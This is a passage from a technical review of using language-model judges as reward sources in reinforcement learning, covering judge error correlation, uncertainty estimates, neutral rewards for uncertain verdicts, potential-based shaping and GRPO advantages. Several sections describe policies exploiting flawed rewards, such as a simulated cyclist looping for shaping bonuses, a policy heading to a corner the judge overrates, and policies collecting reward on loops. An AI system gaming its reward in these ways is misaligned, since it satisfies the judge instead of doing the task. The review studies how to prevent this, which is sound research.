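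Most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not expose these probabilities. Developers can then estimate the spread from repeated ratings, though this requires more calls. Even when the probabilities are available, they can be misleading if the judge explains itself before giving a number. The explanation may settle the rating, so its probability can be close to 100% even if a second run would have argued for a different one. Low variance also doesn't guarantee useful ratings, since a judge that rates everything 3 has zero variance but provides no information.

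### Disagreement among different judges

Asking several models could reveal biases that a single model repeats every time, but only if the models make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer.

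Kohli measured how strongly each pair of judges' errors correlated and converted the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into a number of effective independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, or about two effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes. Using models from different companies helped little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. When the judges compared two responses to a prompt, they provided 1.99 effective votes.

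Disagreement still separated better verdicts from worse ones. The panel was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where it was unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest. But that may not be enough to make withholding worthwhile. The ratio used earlier to compare progress per update is 0.19 with every verdict and 0.21 with only the unanimous ones. That is a small gain for giving up 68% of coverage and paying for nine judges. (The calculation treats a task with three possible answers as a set of right-or-wrong verdicts, so it is only approximate.)

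A panel of judges cannot detect an error when its members all vote for the same wrong answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites Rao and Callison-Burch's study of rubric grading, which examined the most confident errors of one judge, Jev. On those cases, about 96% of language models' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer. Treating such correlated votes as independent can make the combined verdict confidently wrong, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

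A small labelled sample can show whether another judge is worth paying for. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) add a judge only if adding it to those already chosen reduces the panel's error on held-out examples. On one set of human preferences, this rule stopped at a single judge, with a squared error of 0.232, compared with 0.246 for all seven. On another dataset, it chose different judges for different types of prompt. This took 3.5 calls on average and gave an error of 0.188, compared with 0.212 for the full panel.

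### Uncertainty estimates in reward models

A reward model can also produce an uncertainty estimate $u$ alongside its score $r$. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to do this:

- An ensemble of small scoring networks shares one fixed language model. The score is their average, and $u$ is their standard deviation. This adds little cost.
- An ensemble of adapters trains several sets of small changes throughout the language model. It computes $r$ and $u$ in the same way but needs more computing power.
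- Monte Carlo dropout runs one model several times, switching off a different random part of its final internal representation each time, and measures how much the score varies.
- A Bayesian linear head calculates $u=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ in a single pass. Here $z$ is the language model's numerical representation of the response, and the matrix $H$ records which directions the training comparisons covered. Responses that differ from the training data in poorly covered directions get a large $u$.

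Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so one ensemble member could score every response five points higher than another and still agree with it on every comparison. This offset would inflate the standard deviation, so RewardUQ adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

Each method gives each response a range from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$, where $\beta$ sets the width. RewardUQ counts a comparison as confident if the two ranges do not overlap. For example, a comparison between ranges of 1.6 to 2.4 and 0.9 to 1.5 is confident. If the second range widened to 0.6 to 1.8, the comparison would become uncertain, even though neither average score had changed.

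The study ranked the methods by how often they were confident and right, with a penalty for being confident and wrong. The Bayesian head came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one training dataset. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained to score responses. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to overconfidence. The study did not use any of the estimates to train a policy, so a high ranking does not establish that withholding rewards would help.

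Conformal methods instead set the width of the range from labelled data. In the simplest version, a developer scores 500 labelled responses, finds the largest error among the most accurate 90%, say 0.8 points, and extends the range 0.8 points on either side of every new score. These ranges contain the true score about 90% of the time as long as new responses resemble the labelled ones, but this may change as the policy changes. The simplest version gives every response the same width, so it cannot show which scores are unreliable. Other versions scale the width by an estimate such as $u$.

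### An explicit "unsure" answer

The easiest way to measure uncertainty is to give the judge an "unsure" or "no preference" option. Without one, the judge has to pick a winner even when it rates the two responses almost equally. In Yagubyan's study, the judges' separate scores for the two responses differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, but the judges still picked winners when they compared the responses directly.

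Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and asked the judges to assess each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. A judge might still answer "Equal" in one order and pick a winner in the other, so the researchers treated an abstention as stable only if it occurred in both. They measured consistency but not agreement with people, so it is unclear whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

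Some judges rarely answer "no preference", which may reflect a tendency to choose rather than certainty. Ovis2 could give that answer in all 40,000 of its comparisons but did so only 124 times, even though its accuracy was close to chance on two of the four tasks. Müller and Kudenko's other vision model, Qwen3-VL, answered "no preference" in 6% to 7% of comparisons on a different set of tasks, with an accuracy of 60% to 75%.

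### How well confidence sorts good verdicts from bad

Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tested a confidence measure, the vote margin, against real outcomes. Gemini 3 Flash predicted which of two versions of a web page had won an A/B test, in which a company shows each version to some of its visitors and compares the results. The model voted 16 to 20 times on each of 330 tests, with the order of the images balanced. The vote margin is the difference between the two sides' votes divided by the total, so 16 votes to 4 gives 0.6.

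The table shows Cohen's kappa with 95% intervals. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Many recorded winners came from tests without a statistically significant result, so the last column covers only tests with one.

| Verdicts used | Coverage | Kappa, all tests | Kappa, significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
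| Margin of at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.47) | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.56) |
| Margin of at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.30 (0.08 to 0.50) | 0.27 (−0.05 to 0.56) |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.27 (0.01 to 0.52) | 0.17 (−0.15 to 0.49) |

Dropping the closest votes roughly doubled kappa, but requiring a larger margin did not clearly improve it further. The intervals are wide, and Dooskin picked out the 0.6 cut-off after looking at all four rows. Dooskin's company sells the tool, a conflict of interest disclosed in the paper. Using nine votes per test cost about half as much as the full panel and gave a similar result, with a kappa of 0.27 on significant tests at 46% coverage.

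A follow-up on 109 other tests did not confirm the benefit. The judge was unanimous on 33 of them, and its kappa with the real outcomes was −0.10 (−0.20 to 0.00), though the sample is too small to rule out a real effect. Its accuracy on those 33 was 75.8%, while always picking the new version of the page would have scored 93.9%. On the 31 tests where an earlier run had also been unanimous, both runs gave the same verdict. Fifteen practitioners also agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.53, but their predictions matched the real outcomes no better than chance.

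### Testing a measure on the policy's own outputs

Results vary so much between judges and tasks that developers need to test a measure on their own setup before using it to withhold rewards. The labelled sample that they use to look for exploitable errors can serve for this too:

1. Take a few hundred outputs from the current policy, with labels from experts or a reliable program.
2. Run the judge on them with the same prompt, temperature and number of calls as in training, and record each verdict and its confidence.
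3. Sort the outputs into groups by confidence and plot the judge's accuracy in each group. With 100 outputs in a group and an accuracy of 60%, the 95% interval is about 10 points either way, so small differences between groups mean little.
4. Compare each accuracy with what the judge would score by always giving the same answer, or calculate $J$ for each group.
5. Choose the cut-off on half of the sample and check it on the other half, because a cut-off that looks best among several may owe its lead to chance.

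Suppose the judge's accuracy is 94% in the most confident third of verdicts, 88% in the middle third and 58% in the least confident third. Low confidence then helps identify wrong verdicts, so rewards in the last group are candidates for withholding. If the figures are instead 84%, 82% and 83%, withholding the last group would discard a third of the feedback and barely change the error rate. Developers should withhold rewards only if accuracy is clearly lower when the judge's confidence is low.

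## Neutral rewards in games and robot control

A developer who knows which verdicts are uncertain still has to turn them into a reward that teaches the policy nothing. In games and simulated robot control, Lin and colleagues do this by rewarding the change in a learned score. This reward shrinks as the judge's repeated answers disagree more. Müller and Kudenko's method, VLM-PBRS, gives almost the same reward but adds it to a task reward that doesn't come from the judge. Having this separate task reward determines whether the judge's mistakes can change which policy is best or only slow down training.

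### Turning repeated answers into a reward

In these tasks, the judge compares *states*, which are snapshots of the situation, such as the positions of a player, a key and a door. The method of Lin and colleagues has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of consecutive states from the game or simulator.
2. Describe each pair in words to a language model and ask, once or several times, whether the move from the first state to the second was a good one. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the pole might go from leaning by 0.6 radians to leaning by 0.1.
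3. Train a small neural network to give each state a score $\sigma(s)$ that fits the answers.
4. Train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, using the change in score as the reward for each step:

$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the judge prefers one state to the other. If the gap between states $b$ and $a$ is $d = \sigma(b) - \sigma(a)$, the probability that the judge prefers $b$ is

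$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

If a share $c$ of the answers favours $b$, the training loss for that pair is

$$L(d) = -c\,\ln P - (1-c)\ln(1-P)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to $d$ is $P - c$, so the loss is lowest when $P = c$. Solving for the gap gives the log-odds of the votes:

$$d = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With an even split, $c$ is 0.5 and $d$ is $\ln 1 = 0$. The two states get the same score, and moving between them earns nothing. Lin and colleagues prove this case, and the formula extends it to other splits:

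| Votes out of five | Share $c$ | Reward for the move |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 5–0 | 1.0 | No finite limit |

The reward therefore shrinks gradually, and no threshold switches it off. When the vote is unanimous, a larger gap always lowers the loss slightly, so the reward depends on how long the network trains and how freely it can separate the two states. The most consistent verdicts produce the largest rewards, whether or not they are correct.

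Five votes can never split evenly. If a judge answered at random, 37.5% of pairs would still come out 4–1 or 5–0 in either direction, and a network that fit the votes exactly would give those pairs rewards of at least 1.39 in magnitude. In practice, the network has to score many similar states at once, so random votes on neighbouring pairs partly cancel. With only one query per pair, disagreement can show up only through this averaging.

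### Results with real language models

Lin and colleagues tested the method on six tasks. In three grid-world games, the player had to reach a target with zero, one or two locked doors in the way. The other three were simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving an arm to a target and making a one-legged robot hop. Four language models served as judges. The researchers could calculate the correct rankings only in the grid worlds, where they measured accuracy on 1,000 pairs per game. Each cell below shows the accuracy of the model's own rankings, followed by the accuracy of the fitted scores.

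| Game | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked door | 0.69, 0.77 | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.93, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| One locked door | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| Two locked doors | 0.58, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.66 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.99 |

The scores were usually more accurate than the rankings that produced them, because fitting one network to thousands of pairs averages out some of the errors.

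The main comparison was with a *direct reward*, which gives the policy the score of its current state instead of the change in score. Each method used one query per pair and five training runs per setting. In the grid worlds, the score difference beat the direct reward in most cases. With GPT-4 or Llama-3 70B as the judge, policies trained on the score difference learned fastest and reached the highest final reward. With Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, policies trained with either method did not learn to solve the games with locked doors.

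The benefit was smaller on the control tasks. The score difference did better than the direct reward on the arm task, and slightly better on the hopping task with the two stronger judges, but the direct reward did better at hopping with the two weaker judges. The prompt asked which of two states showed better speed, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the weaker models encouraged the robot to go faster instead of just moving forward. If a judge makes that mistake consistently, its votes agree, so the method does not withhold the reward.

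These single-query runs mostly test the form of the reward and provide little evidence about withholding, because the judge had no chance to contradict itself on a pair. In a separate experiment, Mixtral ranked each pair five times. The figure labels in Lin's (2025) master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, show that this experiment covered four tasks: the games with no locked door and one locked door, pole balancing and the arm. Agents trained on five-query score differences learned faster and reached higher rewards than those trained on the three alternatives (single-query score differences, and direct rewards with one or five queries). The improvement was largest in the game with one locked door. The experiment left out the game with two locked doors, where Mixtral had failed, and the hopping task, where its direct reward had done better.

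Querying five times per pair also takes more calls. In the game with one locked door, it takes 11,000 calls to rank 2,200 pairs, compared with 2,200 in the single-query runs. The same 11,000 calls could have ranked 11,000 different pairs once each, and comparing the two approaches would show whether repeating queries is a better use of calls than ranking more pairs.

### Averaging and withholding

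Lin and colleagues simulated judges by taking correct rankings for the game with two locked doors and flipping some at random, which gave data sets with accuracies from 60% to 90%. To imitate repeated queries, they made several copies of the rankings and flipped some in each copy separately. At 60% accuracy, the average return rose from about zero with one query per pair to almost the best possible level with ten.

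Because the errors were independent, repeating the query could recover the right answer. With ten independent votes at 60% accuracy, the majority is right on 63% of pairs, tied on 20% and wrong on 17%. As the number of queries grows, the right answer's share of the votes approaches 60% on every pair, so the reward approaches +0.41 for every good move and −0.41 for every bad one. The improvement comes from averaging the votes, since the method withholds no rewards in the limit.

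Repeating a query would not help with a real judge that was always right on 60% of pairs and always wrong on the rest. Mixtral's improvement with five queries suggests that some of its errors were random, but the simulation cannot show how common random errors are in other judges.

An experiment could isolate the benefit of withholding by training two policies on the same ten votes per pair, one using the majority verdict at full strength and the other using the vote shares. Both would benefit from averaging, so any difference would come from weakening the uncertain verdicts.

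The nearest real evidence comes from *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which extended the method to three cooperative tasks for teams of agents: two agents triggering a pair of switches, a medic working with a rubble-clearer, and five pistons pushing a ball. The researchers noticed a drawback of withholding that is specific to teams. If one agent makes a good move while another makes a bad one, the change is ambiguous to a judge ranking the whole team, so both agents get an uninformative reward. They instead had the judge rank each move from one agent's point of view, which gave separate questions with clearer answers.

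With a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, a second query per pair made learning faster and steadier and raised returns to the best possible level, except in the piston task, where one query was already enough to reach it. On any single pair, the second answer can only confirm the first or cancel it, not outvote it. If the answers were independent and each 70% accurate, both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9%, and they would cancel out the other 42% of the time. The remaining verdicts would be about 84% accurate.

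This fits the idea that cancelling doubtful verdicts helps. However, each setting had only three runs, the second query doubled the judge calls, and the network could still average across similar pairs. In the same study, simulated judges with 70% and 80% accuracy also did much better with four queries than with one, but their errors were again random flips.

### Why a tied vote can still carry a penalty

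A tied vote gives a score difference of zero, but the policy usually receives a negative reward. Lin and colleagues subtracted a constant penalty from every step in all their tasks except the arm task, where they penalised the force applied at the joints. They describe a step penalty as essential because policies exploited both kinds of reward without one. Even a 3–2 vote in favour of a move gives a negative reward if the constant penalty exceeds 0.41.

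Since the penalty is the same for every step, it does not favour one uncertain move over another, but it does favour shorter episodes. This is useful when an episode ends at the goal. In pole balancing, however, an episode can also end because the pole falls, so if the judge is uncertain throughout, the policy can reduce its total penalty by letting the pole fall early.

In tests on the game with one locked door, the score difference worked with a range of penalties, but the direct reward failed with many of them. The direct reward is more sensitive to the penalty because it rewards the policy for staying in a good state. Suppose the goal scores 1.0, the squares next to it score 0.9, and reaching the goal ends the episode. A policy that moves around among those squares receives 0.9 on every step, and it stops receiving this reward once it reaches the goal. With score differences, the policy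 receives nothing for moving among those squares and 0.1 for reaching the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes in a score is a much older idea than using AI judges. Many tasks have a *sparse* reward, given only on success. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards, but an agent can sometimes gain more by collecting these than by completing the task. In 1998, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops to collect the reward repeatedly.

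Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that cannot cause this problem. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which says how promising each state is, and adds the following to the task reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number such as 0.99 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy maximises its *return*, which is the sum of its rewards with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the hints add up to

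$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

When the discounted hints are added up, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The first potential depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the last term vanishes in an endless task with bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1. The hints then add or subtract the same amount for every policy from a given start, so the best policy does not change.

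Episodes that end need one more rule. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that stopping in a state with a high potential leaves part of the bonus in the return, which can change the best policy. The usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero. For example, take a discount factor of 0.9 and an episode that passes through potentials of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 before ending at 0:

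| Step | Hint | Hint after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.250 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | +0.22 | +0.198 |
| 0.8 to the end | −0.80 | −0.648 |
| Total | | −0.200 |

The total is minus the starting potential, so a longer route from the same start to an ending gives the same total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive rewards. However, no policy can raise its overall return by looping.

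The potentials can still affect how quickly the policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning algorithms, adding them has the same effect as starting with different estimates of each action's value. A bad potential function is then equivalent to bad initial estimates, which the policy has to correct through experience.

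### Why the score difference lacks the guarantee

The reward used by Lin and colleagues looks like a potential-based hint but differs in two ways. It leaves out the discount factor, even though the training algorithm discounts future rewards by 0.99, and it replaces the task reward instead of supplementing it. Without the discount factor inside the difference, the terms in the middle no longer cancel completely. In an endless task, the return works out as

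$$-\sigma(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\sigma(s_t)$$

Apart from a constant, this is $(1-\gamma)$ times the return from rewarding the policy with the score of every state it enters. So in an endless task without step penalties, rewarding the score difference leads to the same best policy as rewarding the score itself. The difference may be easier to learn from, but it doesn't protect the policy from a wrong score.

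The two rewards differ when an episode ends. The score difference values the ending as if the policy stayed in the final state forever, while the direct reward gives nothing afterwards. The score difference therefore removes the incentive to wander near the goal, but the policy still depends on the judge to identify the goal. Suppose the judge consistently overrates a corner, scoring it 1.2 and the goal 1.0. If both are equally far away, the policy that maximizes this reward goes to the corner, unless the step penalties for waiting there outweigh the gain. Müller and Kudenko likewise criticize the method because it can learn policies that are not optimal.

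Restoring the discount factor alone would not solve this. With proper potential-based hints and no task reward, every policy would have the same return from a given start, so the reward would not favour any of them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) illustrates this in a navigation task, where the hints add up to the same total whether an episode ends at the goal or in death, and only the task reward distinguishes success from failure.

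### Where in the process to withhold

Researchers can neutralise a comparison the judge is unsure about either before or after fitting the score. Lin and colleagues do it before, by training the score on divided votes. In one demonstration, they set the judge's confidence to 50% for comparisons involving one block of squares in a grid world and to 100% for all others. Outside the block, the scores still rose along the route to the goal. When they set confidence to 50% everywhere, all squares had the same score.

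Fitting the score first and then replacing the reward with zero wherever the judge is unsure breaks the cancellation that makes potential-based hints safe. Suppose the judge is confident that moving from A to B raises the potential by 0.3, but is unsure about the way back. If training withholds the negative rewards on the return trip, the policy gains 0.3 on every lap. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* derives a limit on how much a policy could collect from the positive parts of such a loop. For a six-step loop with a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 5.1, far more than a goal reward of 1. Uncertainty should therefore change the potential function itself, so that any bonus for entering a region is matched by a loss for leaving it.

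A third option is to discard comparisons the judge is unsure about from the data used to fit the score. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with a vision-language model that compares two images from a task. The model describes how well each image meets the goal, then answers with the first image, the second or no preference. The method drops pairs with no preference instead of sending them to a person to relabel. It uses the fitted score directly as the policy's reward.

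Giving a pair a divided vote pulls its two scores together. Dropping the pair instead leaves the network to infer the gap between them from other comparisons, so two states that the judge could not separate may end up with very different scores. The policy still receives a reward in both states, because dropping the pair withholds only the comparison.

RL-VLM-F did well on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. In six of them, it matched or beat training on correct preferences. It is unclear how much discarding pairs contributed, because the methods compared differed in much more than that rule. The judge was more often wrong, and more often had no preference, when the two images showed similar progress, so many of the discarded pairs would probably have added little to training.

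Errors on similar pairs can still do harm if the judge does not abstain. In *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained policies on recorded data and deliberately flipped some of the preference labels. On a drawer-opening task with data from random actions, the success rate was 99% when a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, but zero when flips were more likely for more similar states. On a soccer task, concentrating the flips on similar states did no additional harm. The paper does not report how many labels were flipped in total when flips depended on similarity, so the drop on the drawer task may reflect a larger number of errors as well as which pairs they affected.

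The same researchers found that adjacent frames produced noisy preferences, so they compared only frames some distance apart in time. Ranking consecutive states, as Lin and colleagues do, may therefore be less reliable for a simulated robot, where one step may change very little, than in a grid world, where one step can be clearly good or bad. A designer can avoid the problem by having the judge compare distant states. The score fitted to those comparisons also covers neighbouring states, so the reward can still be the difference between their scores.

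### VLM-PBRS: judge feedback on top of a task reward

VLM-PBRS keeps the comparisons and the discard rule of RL-VLM-F but uses the fitted score as a potential function. Müller and Kudenko map the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, set it to zero in final states and add the resulting hints to a sparse task reward of 1 for each step on which the object is in its goal position. The ceiling of 0.9 ensures that reaching the goal always earns a positive reward, because the policy would still gain 0.1 even if the potential fell from its maximum to zero on that step. This follows a recommendation in their earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

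Every 4,000 steps of training, a small vision-language model compares 20 pairs of images from the policy's recent and earlier experience. The method then updates the potential function and recalculates the stored rewards. The guarantee still holds when the potential function changes during training, according to earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko.

The experiments covered seven tasks with a simulated robot arm. Four were the button, window, drawer and door tasks from the test of the judge's order bias, which belong to a tabletop set called Meta-World. The other three took place in a more cluttered kitchen: opening a microwave, turning a burner knob and flipping a light switch. Müller and Kudenko compared VLM-PBRS with three alternatives:

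- the sparse task reward alone
- a detailed reward written by people, which used exact positions that the judge could not see
- RL-VLM-F, with its score added to the sparse reward

The researchers trained each configuration five times, for a million steps per run. They measured the return on the true task reward, so a policy could not score well just by satisfying the judge. With the sparse reward alone, runs that found the goal by chance improved quickly, but many never found it and their return stayed at zero.

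| Tasks | Judge accuracy | VLM-PBRS against the sparse reward | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window, microwave | 55%, 75% | Better | Similar to VLM-PBRS |
| Button, burner, light switch | 59%, 70%, 60% | Better | Interfered with learning a good policy |
| Drawer, door | 48%, 49% | Slightly better | Fell below the sparse reward |

On the button task, VLM-PBRS even beat the human-written reward. It learned more slowly and less reliably in the kitchen than on the tabletop tasks, so a run may not find the best policy within the training budget, even though the shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

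The comparison with RL-VLM-F is informative because the two methods differed mainly in whether the judge's score acted as a reward or as a potential function. Both learned from the same kind of judge and had the same task reward. However, it isn't a fair test of RL-VLM-F as designed, because Wang and colleagues used larger judges with a two-stage prompt and no task reward, whereas this version used small judges, a single prompt and a task reward.

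Discarding unsure pairs can explain little of the result, because the judge almost never answered "no preference" on the tabletop tasks and the method used nearly every verdict. The judge's bias towards the second image may have caused some withholding by accident. With images in random order, that bias produces contradictory votes on similar pairs, which push the images' scores together as a divided vote would.

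Discarding more pairs might have done little harm. When Müller and Kudenko varied the number of comparisons per batch on the tabletop tasks, 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results, and only 5 was clearly worse. This suggests that above about 10 comparisons per batch, the amount of judge feedback was not the main limit on learning speed. However, these reductions were random, and a rule that discards uncertain pairs could remove pairs that are more useful than average.

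### What happens when the labels are wrong

To study label errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge on the door task with a program that took the correct label and flipped it at a chosen rate. They ran each accuracy level 20 times. Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning, with gains in sample efficiency at 60% accuracy and above. Even when every label was wrong, the policy still learned to earn the true task reward. This is much stronger evidence of protection against label errors than a test with random flips, because labels that are all wrong cannot average out to the right answer.

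The paper gives two accounts of how wrong labels affected learning speed. It reports that runs with an accuracy below 50% tended to do worse than the sparse reward early in training, but also that all VLM-PBRS runs outperformed the sparse reward, perhaps because even misleading hints made the policy explore more. Both could be true if the low-accuracy runs started behind and later moved ahead, but the text gives no numbers for the size or timing of either effect. The experiment therefore supports the claim that wrong labels need not ruin the final policy, but does not show whether they slow training overall.

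The result also covers only one task, where exploration may matter a lot because many runs with the sparse reward never reach the goal. In a task where the policy could easily find the goal without help, misleading hints would help less and might only cause delay.

### Final quality, speed or neither

| Design | Can a confident judge error change the best policy? | Evidence that withholding speeds up learning |
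|---|---|---|
| Score difference (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Repeated queries helped, but the tests do not separate withholding from averaging |
| Discarded pairs with a direct reward (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | None that isolates the discard rule |
| Discarded pairs with potential-based hints (Müller and Kudenko) | No, if the task reward is correct | Hints beat the sparse reward, but discarding was rare |

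Only VLM-PBRS protects final quality against confident mistakes, because it combines potential-based hints with a separate task reward. The score difference may protect learning speed, because a judge that contradicts itself has less influence on each update. It can also improve final quality when errors are random and the judge answers often enough, but a consistent error can still lead the policy to the wrong goal. Discarding unsure pairs may protect speed, final quality or neither, depending on how the network generalizes to the pairs left out of its training.

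The stronger guarantee holds only if something other than the judge can detect success. For example, a simulator can check whether a drawer is open, so the judge only has to suggest which states look promising. If the judge is the only source of reward, there is no separate task reward for potential-based hints to leave unchanged, and the quality of the final policy depends on the verdicts kept for training.

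## Neutral rewards in language-model training

In GRPO, a reward of zero acts as a penalty whenever the group's average is above zero. To make an uncertain verdict neutral, a developer has to choose a reward that gives the response an advantage of zero.

### A group with two uncertain verdicts

Suppose the policy answers a prompt eight times. The judge accepts three responses with a reward of 1, rejects three with a reward of 0 and is unsure about the other two. The table shows the advantages under four ways of handling those two responses.

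| Treatment of the uncertain pair | Accepted | Rejected | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reward of 0, then mask their loss | +1.29 | −0.77 | No update |
| Reward equal to the mean of the other six | +1.15 | −1.15 | 0 |
| Remove them before computing advantages | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update |

In the first row, an uncertain response gets the same penalty as a rejected one. If the judge accepts $k$ of $G$ responses and the others score 0, each zero gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$, so the penalty grows as the policy improves and the judge accepts more responses. With six accepted responses and two uncertain ones, each uncertain one gets −1.73. The judge scores the six accepted responses equally, so the whole update comes from its uncertainty about the other two.

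Some systems, such as the one from ByteDance and Tsinghua University described in *DAPO* (2025), score right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. On this scale, a 0 for uncertain responses is neutral only when acceptances and rejections balance, as they do in the group above. With five acceptances and one rejection, each uncertain response gets −0.71, and with one acceptance and five rejections it gets +0.71. A fixed middle value therefore penalises answers the judge is unsure about on easy prompts and rewards them on hard ones. Rescaling can also turn a 0 meant as "unsure" into the score for a wrong answer. The example settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* convert rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, so 0 becomes −1.

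A short derivation shows what each choice teaches. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge is confident about a response, and $\mu$ the average reward of the responses it is confident about. Giving the rest a reward of 0 makes the policy's average reward $c\mu$, and training follows the gradient

$$\nabla(c\mu) = c\,\nabla\mu + \mu\,\nabla c$$

The first term improves the responses that the judge can assess. The second makes the policy produce more responses of the kind the judge is confident about, whether or not they are better. Giving uncertain responses the mean reward $\mu$ removes the second term. Computing the advantages with zeros and then masking the uncertain responses leaves $\mu(1-c)\nabla c$, because the zeros still lower the baseline for everything else. In the example, $c$ is 0.75 and $\mu$ is 0.5, so the weight on $\nabla c$ is 0.5 with zero rewards, 0.125 with masking afterwards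 and 0 with the mean. (The derivation assumes large groups and ignores the division by the standard deviation.)

### Substituting the group mean

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, use the mean in this way when training a small language model on medical and scientific questions. Two judges rate each response against a rubric, and the procedure treats strong disagreement between them as uncertainty:

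1. Take the gap between the two ratings and divide it by the width of the scale, which is 4 points on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Mark every rollout whose result exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a gap of 1.2 points.
3. Average the rewards of the unmarked rollouts in the group.
4. Give that average to each marked rollout as its reward.
5. Compute the advantages as usual.

Each marked rollout receives the average reward of the unmarked rollouts in its group. This leaves the group mean unchanged, so the marked rollout has an advantage of zero. With a suitable threshold, the method raised the trained model's scores.

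Substitution also makes the other responses' advantages larger in magnitude, because the copies reduce the group's standard deviation. If verdicts are kept for $n$ of $G$ rollouts, the advantages of those rollouts grow by a factor of $\sqrt{G/n}$, which is a 15% increase in the example. If only one acceptance and one rejection were kept out of eight, their advantages would be +2 and −2. The update averages over all eight rollouts, so each of the two would have a weight of 2/8, or 0.25. Removing the other six and averaging over the remaining two would give each a weight of 0.5. Substitution is therefore more cautious when few verdicts are kept.

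A neutral treatment can discard a correct verdict along with a wrong one. In one of Liu and colleagues' training logs, the question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the response argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rated it 1.96. The gap is 76% of the scale, so the response had no direct effect on the policy, even though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had correctly given it a low rating.

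Liu and colleagues also tried storing the discarded rollouts and using them in an extra loss term 10, 20 or 50 steps later. None of the versions that finished training did better than leaving the rollouts out.

### Masking the loss

A mask multiplies a response's part of the loss by zero. This removes the direct update from that response, but the response's placeholder reward can still shift the advantages of the others, as the second row of the table shows. To avoid this, the code also has to leave the response out when it computes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

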